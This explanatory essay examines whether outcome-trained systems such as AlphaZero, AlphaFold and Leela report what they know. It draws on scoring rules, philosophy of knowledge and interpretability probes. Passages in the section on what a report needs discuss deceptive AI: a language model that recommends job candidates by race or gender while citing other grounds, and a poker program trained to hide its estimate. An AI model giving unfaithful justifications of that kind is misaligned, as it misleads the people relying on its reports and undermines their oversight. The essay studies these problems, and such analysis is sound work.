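# Why a system that outperforms people need not report honestly what it knows

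## Training against outcomes: how a system comes to outperform people

Most modern artificial intelligence systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network turns an input, such as a chess position or a protein sequence, into an output, such as a move or a three-dimensional shape. To train it, engineers compute a score for how bad each output was, called the loss, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. What the network becomes good at depends heavily on where that score comes from.

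Some tasks allow outcome training, in which the score for an action or a prediction comes from what actually happens. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss whatever anyone thought of the moves, and a laboratory can measure a protein and compare the measurement with the prediction. Outcome training has produced programs that play board games better than any person, and a program that predicts many protein structures about as accurately as experiments determine them. But a system can learn to make good moves or accurate predictions without learning to report honestly, that is, to give answers that match its own best estimates. This can happen because of what the training rewards.

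### Where the score comes from

Much of the data that AI systems learn from is a record of what people did. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of human text, and it scores better when it gives a higher probability to the word the writer used. A chess program can learn the same way from a database of human games. Suppose that in one position nine players out of ten capture a pawn, which loses against correct play, while the tenth finds a quiet move that wins. The program gets the best possible score for imitation by giving the losing capture a probability of 90%. It would score worse if it gave 90% to the winning move.

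An imitator can still play somewhat better than the average player. If it always plays its most probable move, it avoids many of the blunders that individual players make, and engineers can add a search on top. Predicting text can also take more skill than the writer had, because some text records things the writer measured or looked up. But the model is still trained to predict what people wrote or played, and nothing in the loss pushes it towards a move that nobody in the database would have played.

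Training on human ratings shifts a system's parameters towards answers that people rate highly. The system can learn to produce better answers than its raters could, since people often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. But this training can also steer the system away from good answers that raters fail to recognise. In chess, for example, a rater who would have captured a pawn will probably mark down a quiet move, even if the quiet move wins the game and the capture loses. Training on outcomes would reward the quiet move because it wins, regardless of the rater's opinion.

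DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved from imitation to self-play with its programs for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained early versions of AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had the program play against itself. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, and within three days it had found strategies that human players had not discovered in the game's long history. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

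Performance still has other limits. In chess, most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so a system can improve only so far. Computing power is another limit, as are the number and quality of measurements outside games. The method also needs frequent, indisputable verdicts. Board games supply these, but few of the questions people ask each other do. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, still wants to extend the approach. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, he argued that AI should move from its "era of human data" to an "era of experience".

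### AlphaZero's loop

The clearest example is AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a single method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its designers gave it the rules of each game and a few technical facts, such as the typical number of legal moves, but no human games or advice about strategy.

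The system is built around one neural network, which takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a number between −1 and +1 (the value) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are noise.

Before each move, the program searches by simulating 800 short lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy rates as likely, and that have led to positions with high values. When a line reaches a position the program has not looked at before, the network evaluates that position; when a line reaches the end of the game, the program scores it by the rules. The program then counts how often the search went down each first move and converts the counts into proportions, called the search probabilities.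 These are usually a better guide than the policy alone, because the search looks ahead and averages over many evaluations, so errors in single positions tend to cancel.

AlphaZero picks its move from these proportions, does the same for the opponent, and continues until the game ends. Each position is then labeled with its search probabilities and the game's final result, and training adjusts the network to match both. The improved network plays the next games, where its search starts from better guesses and so produces better labels.

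The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where

- z is the result of the game from the point of view of the side to move: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win;
- v is the network's value output, its estimate of z;
- π is the list of search probabilities, one for each move;
- p is the list of probabilities from the network's policy output, and π·log p means multiplying each search probability by the logarithm of the matching policy probability and adding up the products;
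- θ stands for all the parameters, ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares, and c for a small constant. This is the regularising term, which keeps the parameters from growing large and makes the network less likely to memorise its examples.

Suppose the search gives three moves weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy had given them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that the value output was 0.3 and the side to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second is about 1.40, and would have been about 0.90, its minimum, if the policy had matched the search. If the side to move had lost, the first term would have been 1.69.

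The second term trains the network to imitate the program's own search instead of a person. The label z and the finished games that the search reaches tie the whole loop to reality, but not completely. When McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) retrained the system to study it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they let the program resign in 80% of its self-play games once its value output put its expected score at 5% or less. They had it play only the other 20% to the end. In the 80% where it could resign, the network's own estimate could determine the label.

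DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. After about four hours, its rating passed that of Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship. In 100-game matches at a minute a move, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Both opponents were programs running on settings that DeepMind chose, and the claim to superhuman play rests on such programs having already beaten human champions, in chess in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, and in shogi only recently. AlphaZero also independently rediscovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings.

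### AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained it on structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, by the end of April 2018. The main part of the loss aligns the predicted structure with the measured one on each local piece in turn and adds up the distances between predicted and measured atom positions, capped so that a few large errors do not dominate. Smaller terms score side tasks, such as predicting the local accuracy of the structure. The team also used a first version of the network to predict structures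 for about 356,000 sequences that had no measured structure, then trained the final version on a mixture of three parts predictions to one part archive data. Jumper and colleagues report that the design reaches high accuracy on archive data alone and that the extra material improves it. In CASP14, a blind test in 2020 on structures not yet public, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold is trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the archive, which is very good evidence about a protein's shape but not quite the same as its shape in a living cell.

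### Proper scoring rules

AlphaZero's value output and AlphaFold's forecast of its own accuracy are both estimates of something uncertain, and a loss can reward such estimates well or badly. Statisticians worked out the difference long before neural networks became important, by studying scoring rules, which score a forecast based on what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if they would always expect a worse score by doing so. Much of the early use of scoring rules was in weather forecasting.

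The logarithmic rule, or log loss, charges the forecaster the negative natural logarithm of the probability that she gave to what actually occurred. Take an event with a true probability of 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she pays −log 0.7 = 0.357 when it happens and −log 0.3 = 1.204 when it does not, and on average

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611.

If she reports 0.9, she pays only 0.105 when it happens, but 2.303 when it does not:

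0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765.

The exaggeration lowers her loss seven times in ten but raises it on average. Whatever the true probability, she does best on average by reporting it. If the true probability is t and she reports q, her average loss is −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q), and setting the slope of this to zero gives q = t, the only minimum.

Many natural-looking rules lack this property. The table gives the average penalty for four reports under four rules when the true probability is 0.7. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome rated more likely fails to occur, 0 if it occurs, and 0.5 if the two outcomes are rated equally likely. The linear score is one minus the probability given to the actual outcome.

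| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Zero-one score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the first two rules, the accurate report has the lowest expected penalty. The zero-one score, used by any test that only counts right answers, gives the same penalty for a report of 0.7 as for complete certainty, so it is proper but not strictly proper. The linear score is worse, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming certainty every time. This problem also arises in practice. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for choosing between statistical models that adds the squared error of the forecast's average to the forecast's spread. A forecaster gets the best expected score under that criterion by naming a single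 value, which hides all her uncertainty.

AlphaZero's two loss terms are each lowest when the network predicts its target accurately. The policy term is log loss measured against the search probabilities instead of the true ones, so the policy that minimises it equals the search's own distribution over moves. The value term uses squared error. The average of (z − v)² is the variance of z, which the network cannot change, plus the squared gap between v and the average of z, so it is lowest when v equals that average. If a position leads to a win half the time, a draw 30% of the time and a loss 20% of the time, the average result is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the variance is 0.61. The average squared error is then 0.61 for a value of 0.3 and 0.86 for an overconfident 0.8.

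The value output v is only one number, though. A position with no draws in which one side wins 65% of the time and loses 35% also averages 0.3, so v is the same for both. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, squared error on the average is proper but not strictly proper, because it rewards an accurate expected result but does not constrain the rest of the forecast. The expected result is also for AlphaZero playing against itself, with some randomness in its choice of moves, so v does not give a club player's chances from the same position.

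The guarantee concerns the forecaster's expected score, so it makes stating one's best estimate the best policy but doesn't make that estimate good. For a good estimate, the network needs a great many outcomes. Altering the rule can also easily break the guarantee. Forecasters often express a score as an improvement on some reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that the resulting score is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

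### What the loss leaves out

AlphaZero's loss depends on p, v and the size of the parameters. Training tends to keep any computation that helps the network get p and v right, whatever form it takes, and the loss would be no lower if a person could follow that computation. The skill also does not spread by itself to similar tasks. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same method learned three games, but that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Answering questions about shogi differs even more from playing shogi than playing Go does.

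Some of a system's reports could be trained against outcomes in the same way. "White scores 0.3 on average from here" is a forecast that anyone can check by playing the games, which is roughly how v is trained. "The rook move was right because the black king was exposed" is harder to check. The game's result, z, is evidence of whether the move was good but hardly any evidence of whether that was the reason, so there is no outcome to compare the explanation with. Human raters could score the explanation, but the score would then depend on what sounds right to people, and training against outcomes removed that dependence. The objective rewards good moves and accurate forecasts, but not accurate explanations.

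## Knowing, being right, and reporting honestly

A drone flying through a wood can use a laser scanner to work out where the branches are. Its operator may receive the same scan but see only a cloud of dots. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that a machine can know more than the person questioning it, even when both have the same data. The drone's competence is how well it does its task, which anyone can measure by counting collisions. Its estimate of the distance to the nearest branch is latent knowledge, meaning information that a system uses to act or predict but does not state. While the drone flies well, the operator needs that estimate only when she wants to know something the flight doesn't show, such as whether a wider drone would fit through the same gap.

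Friedl and colleagues call a fact latent for a person who cannot observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. People most want a capable system's latent knowledge about facts that are latent for them, but they are also least able to check its answers about those facts.

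### True answers and honest answers

Suppose a weather station records temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, and someone asks a system that reads the station's data whether the sun shone yesterday. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it equals the true value. If Y is the thing asked about and y is the answer, the answer is truthful when Y = y. Honesty depends on the system's own picture of the world, which they represent as a model, A, that may differ from how the world really works. An answer y is honest if, given the system's observations o, no other value is more probable on its model:

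Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

If the system's model gives sunshine a probability of 0.8 based on the readings, "sunny" is the honest answer even if the day was overcast. In that case, "cloudy" would have been dishonest, although true.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest mistakes with two football referees who must rule on offside. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he follows one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. The other wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he discounts their correct signal that a goal was onside and rules it offside. He is also honest, but his error comes from his own bad model of the situation. One could add a third referee who has taken a bribe himself. If he calls a player offside while believing him onside, and the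 player happens to be offside, his call is true but dishonest.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar distinction in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He divided truthfulness into accuracy, the care a person takes to reach true beliefs, and sincerity, her disposition to say what she believes. The suspicious referee has sincerity without much accuracy. Williams's truthfulness is a character trait, and so a wider notion than the "truthful" of Friedl and colleagues, which applies to any correct answer, however someone reached it. A proper scoring rule rewards both accuracy and sincerity, but only in the statements it scores.

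What counts as honest also depends on what the question asks for. Suppose a chess engine's estimate for some position is a 48% chance that White wins, 10% for a draw and 42% that White loses, and someone asks how the game will end. Friedl and colleagues distinguish four ways to take such a question:

- Is there a result that the system outright believes will happen? With these numbers, probably not.
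- How probable is each result? The honest answer is the three percentages.
- What is the average result? Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, it is 0.06, which looks like a prediction of a draw, the least likely outcome.
- What is the best guess? White wins.

Their definition of honesty covers only the system's best guess, and they note that the other readings would need their own definitions. They chose it partly because chatbots mostly make plain assertions. Under this definition, "White wins" is equally honest whether the system gives it a 48% or a 99% chance, so a perfectly honest system could still leave its listener badly misinformed about how sure to be.

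Stated probabilities avoid that problem and are judged by calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still tell people very little. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, even if she knows each evening exactly what the next day will bring and hides it. A calibration check would not penalize her, but a proper scoring rule would. Her Brier penalty would average 0.42 a day, compared with zero if she stated what she knew. People often have the opposite problem of being honest but badly calibrated, as when they sincerely say they are 90% sure and turn out to be right far less often.

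### Knowing how and knowing that

The examples so far have involved knowledge that fits into a sentence or a number, but some of a skilled player's knowledge may not. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that merely telling a stupid chess player truths, however many, would not make him a clever one. He concluded that knowing how to do something is an ability, and that it differs in kind from knowing that something is the case.

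His best-known argument is a regress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How* gives several versions of it. Suppose that acting intelligently always required a person to consider some proposition first. Considering a proposition is also something people do well or badly. To do it intelligently, the person would have to consider another proposition, and so on, and she would never act. For example, a chess player who knows the maxim that rooks belong on open files still has to judge whether it matters in the current position, and a second maxim about when to apply the first would raise the same problem.

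Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. The regress does not start, because people use knowledge without stopping to consider it. Someone leaving a room turns the handle without first thinking that handles open doors. A harder objection concerns a learner beside a pool. His instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells him, "That is a way you could swim." The learner now knows a proposition about how to swim, but he may still drown if he jumps in.

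Stanley and Williamson answer that the learner knows the proposition in the wrong form. He must know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, representing the way of swimming in the form that guides his own movements. Many philosophers doubt that this helps. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot close the gap, and other critics suspect that the phrase is just another name for ability. Carlotta Pavese, who defends the idea, compares practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. Her version extends naturally to machines, because a game engine contains such instructions.

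This dispute matters less to the question of honest reporting than one might expect. If Ryle is right, part of a skill is not something anyone could report. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the swimmer knows a proposition, but her grasp of it may amount to little more than "like this", and a listener who can't swim learns almost nothing from hearing that. Neither view implies that a person who can do something can also describe how she does it. Conversely, Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a difficult stunt that she cannot perform herself.

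### What a report needs

A report is an output meant to tell someone that something is the case, and an honest one depends on four things.

Honest reporting requires a proposition, something that can be true or false, in a language that the system and its audience share. A concept is not enough. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a network in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, which could represent either the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Friedl and colleagues assume that a shared language exists, since every question in their framework names a variable that also appears in the system's own model. They list this assumption as a limitation because an advanced system might divide up the world quite differently from the people asking.

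The system also needs an estimate of whether the proposition is true, a channel for stating it, and a dependable link between the two, so that the statement changes when the estimate changes. A single honest answer doesn't establish this link, because a system that answered at random would sometimes state its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues therefore call a policy honest only if every answer it gives is honest, and an agent honest only if its policies stay honest under every change in its circumstances. They also explain that scoring rules don't solve this problem, because a scoring rule rewards a forecaster for each honest forecast, while people want a finished system to answer honestly when no reward will follow.

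Hard cases show how much these conditions require, and how much they leave out.

An endgame table is a database of every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it by working backwards from all the possible checkmates, and each entry gives the result with best play on both sides. The table is never wrong. It also meets all four conditions, though nobody would say it understands anything. It gives no reasons, but it isn't withholding any, because it contains only positions and results. So a machine can report honestly, in this thin sense, without having a mind.

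Poker programs bluff, because bluffing wins money. Take a simplified final round with 100 chips in the pot, in which the program holds either the winning hand or a worthless one and may bet 100 more. If it bet only on winning hands, each bet would be an honest signal of strength, and a sensible opponent would always fold. The program does better if one in three of its bets is a bluff. The opponent must then pay 100 for a chance at 200, and on average calling gains him nothing:

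1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0.

The opponent gains nothing by folding either, so he sometimes folds and the program wins the pot with a worthless hand. The program uses an estimate of how strong its hand is, but its only output is a bet, and under the rules of poker a bet doesn't mean "my hand is good". The program is not lying, since it asserts nothing. But its results depend on keeping its bets from revealing its estimate, so training it on chips won would push it away from a dependable link between the two.

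Experts often judge well without being able to say how. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) gives the example of a taster who knows, through his skill at tasting, that a wine is a Bordeaux. Suppose he has no idea which features of the taste he is relying on. He can report where the wine comes from, and anyone can check his answer against the label, but he cannot report how he knows. Encouraging him to be frank would not help, because he has no estimate of what those features are. The same taster therefore meets the four conditions for one question about the wine and fails them for another, so the conditions apply to a system and a particular proposition together.

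People also sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many such cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain the choice. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it. This doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because the experimenters had removed every ordinary reason for preferring one pair. Someone who picks the cheapest stockings can probably say correctly that they chose by price.

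The stocking-choosers meet all four conditions. They had an opinion about why they had chosen, had words for it, and stated it sincerely. But they lacked a faithful explanation, one that gives the reasons that actually produced the decision. That requires the estimate itself to come from the process that made the choice, and theirs seems to have come from general ideas about why people like stockings. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the same danger in a language model that interviews job candidates. The model could recommend someone because of race or gender and justify the recommendation on different grounds, and an employer who saw only the justification would have no good way to tell.

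Lastly, suppose a calibrated weather forecaster publishes only a probability of rain each day. Her forecasts are honest and useful, but she doesn't explain them. She could give her reasons in a newspaper column, whereas the wine-taster would have none to give.

| Case | What the report would be about | Shared proposition | Estimate | Channel | Dependable link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame table | Result of a position | Yes | Yes, always right | Yes | Yes |
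| Poker program | Strength of its hand | Yes | Yes | Only bets | No |
| Wine-taster | Where the wine is from | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wine-taster | How he can tell | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| Stocking-chooser | Why she chose that pair | Yes | Yes, but wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Forecaster | Chance of rain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecaster | Why rain is likely | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Whether an engine believes anything

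One might object that a game engine has no beliefs, so asking whether its outputs match them makes no sense. In 2021 AI researchers argued about this online after one of them posed the challenge of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. KataGo was then the strongest program available to the public. Some participants replied that it knew nothing in the human sense. A game it had lost in training might survive only as a slight change in one parameter, and a person who discovered that change would have learned nothing about Go. Others thought the program obviously knew who was likely to win in most ordinary positions and whether a given move would kill a group of stones.

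The participants mostly disagreed about what the word "know" requires. If a thing knows whatever an observer could work out by studying it, then a rock knows the laws of physics, which is absurd. One participant suggested that to know something is to have a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can extract the fact fairly easily. People still disagreed about whether this definition covers simple programs. A sorting program sorts lists, and it is not clear what saying that it knows how to sort adds.

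Herrmann and Levinstein offer more exact tests, designed for language models. They reject the common argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. That argument relies on inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth some of the time because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A language model might likewise track which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein think the answer could turn out to be no. They propose four standards for judging whether something inside a model is belief-like, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

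- Accuracy: the internal estimates are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the estimates fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same estimate as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method of reading the estimates also works on combined sentences, such as two facts joined by "and".
- Uniformity: one method of reading the estimates works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
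- Use: the model relies on the estimates in producing its output, so that altering them changes what it does.

They want all four because none is enough alone. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal numbers, to tell when a language model was processing a true sentence. The probe was right over 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, since a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would be about as consistent as one that tracked truth. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since in one study the internal pattern that marked truth differed between positive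 and negative sentences about the same cities.

Even a model that met all four standards might not be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to inform. Their standards can establish, contrary to the objection, that the system has an estimate, but not that its statements reliably reflect that estimate.

AlphaZero's value output, which estimates the result of the game, does fairly well by these standards. The program could hardly play so well if the estimate were usually far off. It clearly uses the estimate, because changing the values would change the moves that the search picks. The output also meets the standard of uniformity, since the same output covers every position. It does worst on coherence. Turning or mirroring a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of a position, so a coherent estimate would be the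 same for all eight, but in practice Go networks tend to give slightly different numbers. The output also can't express a combined claim, such as "White will win and the black king is in danger", because it can represent only an expected result.

That leaves the engine with something like a belief on one narrow subject. Whether to call it a belief seems to me a matter of vocabulary, and Chalmers suggests avoiding the question by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 without deciding whether it thinks. An honest report requires only this kind of attitude from the system. Friedl and colleagues similarly represent a system's beliefs as a model of cause and effect and make no claim about consciousness.

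The objection is stronger when the question is why a move is good. One participant in the 2021 debate imagined that some of what a Go program knows might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with weights that have no shorter description. If so, the program has no estimate of any proposition that a player would recognise as a reason. It would be like the wine-taster, and training it to be more honest would not help until somebody built the estimate it lacks. But if a chess network contains an estimate that the black king is exposed, and uses it to choose a move, then the program has a reason that it doesn't state. A program's play might look the same either way. Researchers can try to find out by looking inside the network. Unlike psychologists, they can read every number in the system they study and change any of them to see what happens.

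## What a chess or Go engine reports, and what it knows without reporting

Given a position, a modern chess engine reports a move, an evaluation such as +0.45, and a principal variation, which is the sequence of moves that its search rates best for both sides. People often read more into these outputs than they contain.

### What the outputs claim

The engine's move is an action, like a bet in poker. Read as advice, it means only that the search ranked no other move higher. The principal variation is a forecast of how the game would go if both sides chose their moves by this search. Its later moves rest on much less search than its first ones, and the variation doesn't identify the feature of the position that made the line good.

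Chess engines traditionally gave evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish's documentation now defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 as equal chances for both sides with a nearly 100% chance of a draw. The developers' announcement, reproduced in darmar's forum post *Stockfish evaluation* (2025), adds that this assumes an equally strong opponent.

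The developers get these percentages by counting. Their scripts go through the records of a huge number of games and tally how often each evaluation came before a win, a draw or a loss. An example entry in *WDL model*, the guide to the scripts, shows that an evaluation of 35 centipawns on the first move came before a draw 668,132 times. The developers then fit a curve to the tallies. The parameters for the version of 1 September 2026 appear in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). For a position in which the players have exchanged about a quarter of the material, they make the chance of winning at evaluation x

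W(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − x) / 0.2)),

where exp(y) is the number 2.718 raised to the power y. The chance of losing is W(−x), and draws make up the rest.

| Displayed evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design, has a network that directly outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning and also predicts which player will own each point of the Go board at the end. KataGo doesn't use the ownership forecast to choose moves. Its developer added the forecast to speed up training, which checks it against the final board.

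These probabilities forecast results between fallible players of the engine's own strength, not the result of perfect play. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position has a fixed result, either a win, a draw or a loss, but for most positions nobody knows which. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that programs like AlphaZero win games against themselves with both colours, which could not happen if they played perfectly.

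Such a forecast can be excellent and still differ from the theoretical result. Suppose two positions are both drawn with perfect play, but in one of them Black must find the only saving move six times in a row. A good forecast gives White better chances there. A commenter on *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, similarly argued that a player who wanted the highest possible rating would steer opponents towards positions where they go wrong, which perfect play doesn't require.

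### Knowledge inside chess networks

In 2021 McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They took positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play and had a program compute the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts, such as king safety and threats, came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. The team wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained probes to predict each concept from the 16,384 numbers that a layer of the network computes, and penalised probes for relying on too many of them. They also trained probes to predict the concepts from the bare board, and others to predict random targets, to check that the probes weren't computing the concepts themselves.

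The probes recovered many concepts. They predicted Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. (An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.) They also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, with accuracy that rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead. They did badly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The network may not represent those, or may represent them in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

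McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all twelve where the estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture that is about to happen because Stockfish's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account straight away.

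A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether a network uses such information. They studied the part of Leela that chooses moves, with its search switched off, so that any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela outputs the knight move, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had already worked out the rook move.

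They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. For each, they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding a piece, choosing a change that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the real board while replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the output changed a lot, that square held information the network needed.

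The square where the follow-up move would land, h4 in the example, mattered far more than most others. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in layer 10 of 15 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential of 61 other squares lowered them by only 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a single number, out of roughly 1.5 million of its type, that controls how much information passes from the follow-up's square back to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the follow-up move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a similar probe on a network with random parameters.

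The follow-up move is latent knowledge in a fairly strict sense, since the network uses it to choose the first move but outputs only the first. It is also easy to extract, because anyone can play the knight move and Black's reply and see what Leela does next. The result covers only difficult tactical positions that Leela solves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

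Leela's chess network sometimes finds the right move and plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final move-choosing stage to each intermediate layer, to see what it would have played if the calculation had stopped there. Among the harder puzzles, they collected 8,648 in which an intermediate layer had the solution and the final output did not. In 45.6% of them, the solution led to forced checkmate. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, and probes could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy.

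The later layers seem to favor safe moves too strongly. The solutions were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play, which works in ordinary games but carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. The training objective did not require this preference. On these puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets would have put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, but such positions probably never came up in training.

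The network's two outputs were also inconsistent. In 97.0% of these puzzles, Leela evaluated the position after the right move more highly than the position after the move it chose. Comparing the two evaluations would therefore have revealed the right move. The complete engine does compare them, and with enough search it finds the solution.

### Evaluations against the truth

Endgame tables allow a direct check on an engine because their results are never wrong. *Truth From Zero?*, a 2017 blog post, proposed such a test for AlphaZero and noted that the seven-piece tables include wins that take over 500 moves. Haque and colleagues later ran one on Leela. They counted a move as a mistake if it changed the theoretical result, for example by turning a win into a draw.

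On positions with four pieces, Leela's strong network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than a version from early in its training, but it still made some. In a sample of over 800,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, Leela played the drawn ones much worse than the winning ones. A little search removed most of the errors. In one position, though, two king moves won and another drew, and the engine needed 12,000 simulations before it stopped preferring the drawing move.

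These counts cover moves, not evaluations, so they don't show how often Leela played a correct move while misjudging the position. There is good reason to expect this, because choosing a move only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose an engine evaluates three moves at +2.1, +1.9 and +0.4 when all three lead to a draw. Any of the three is a correct move, but all three evaluations are wrong. An engine that overrated every move by the same amount would play as well as one that overrated none.

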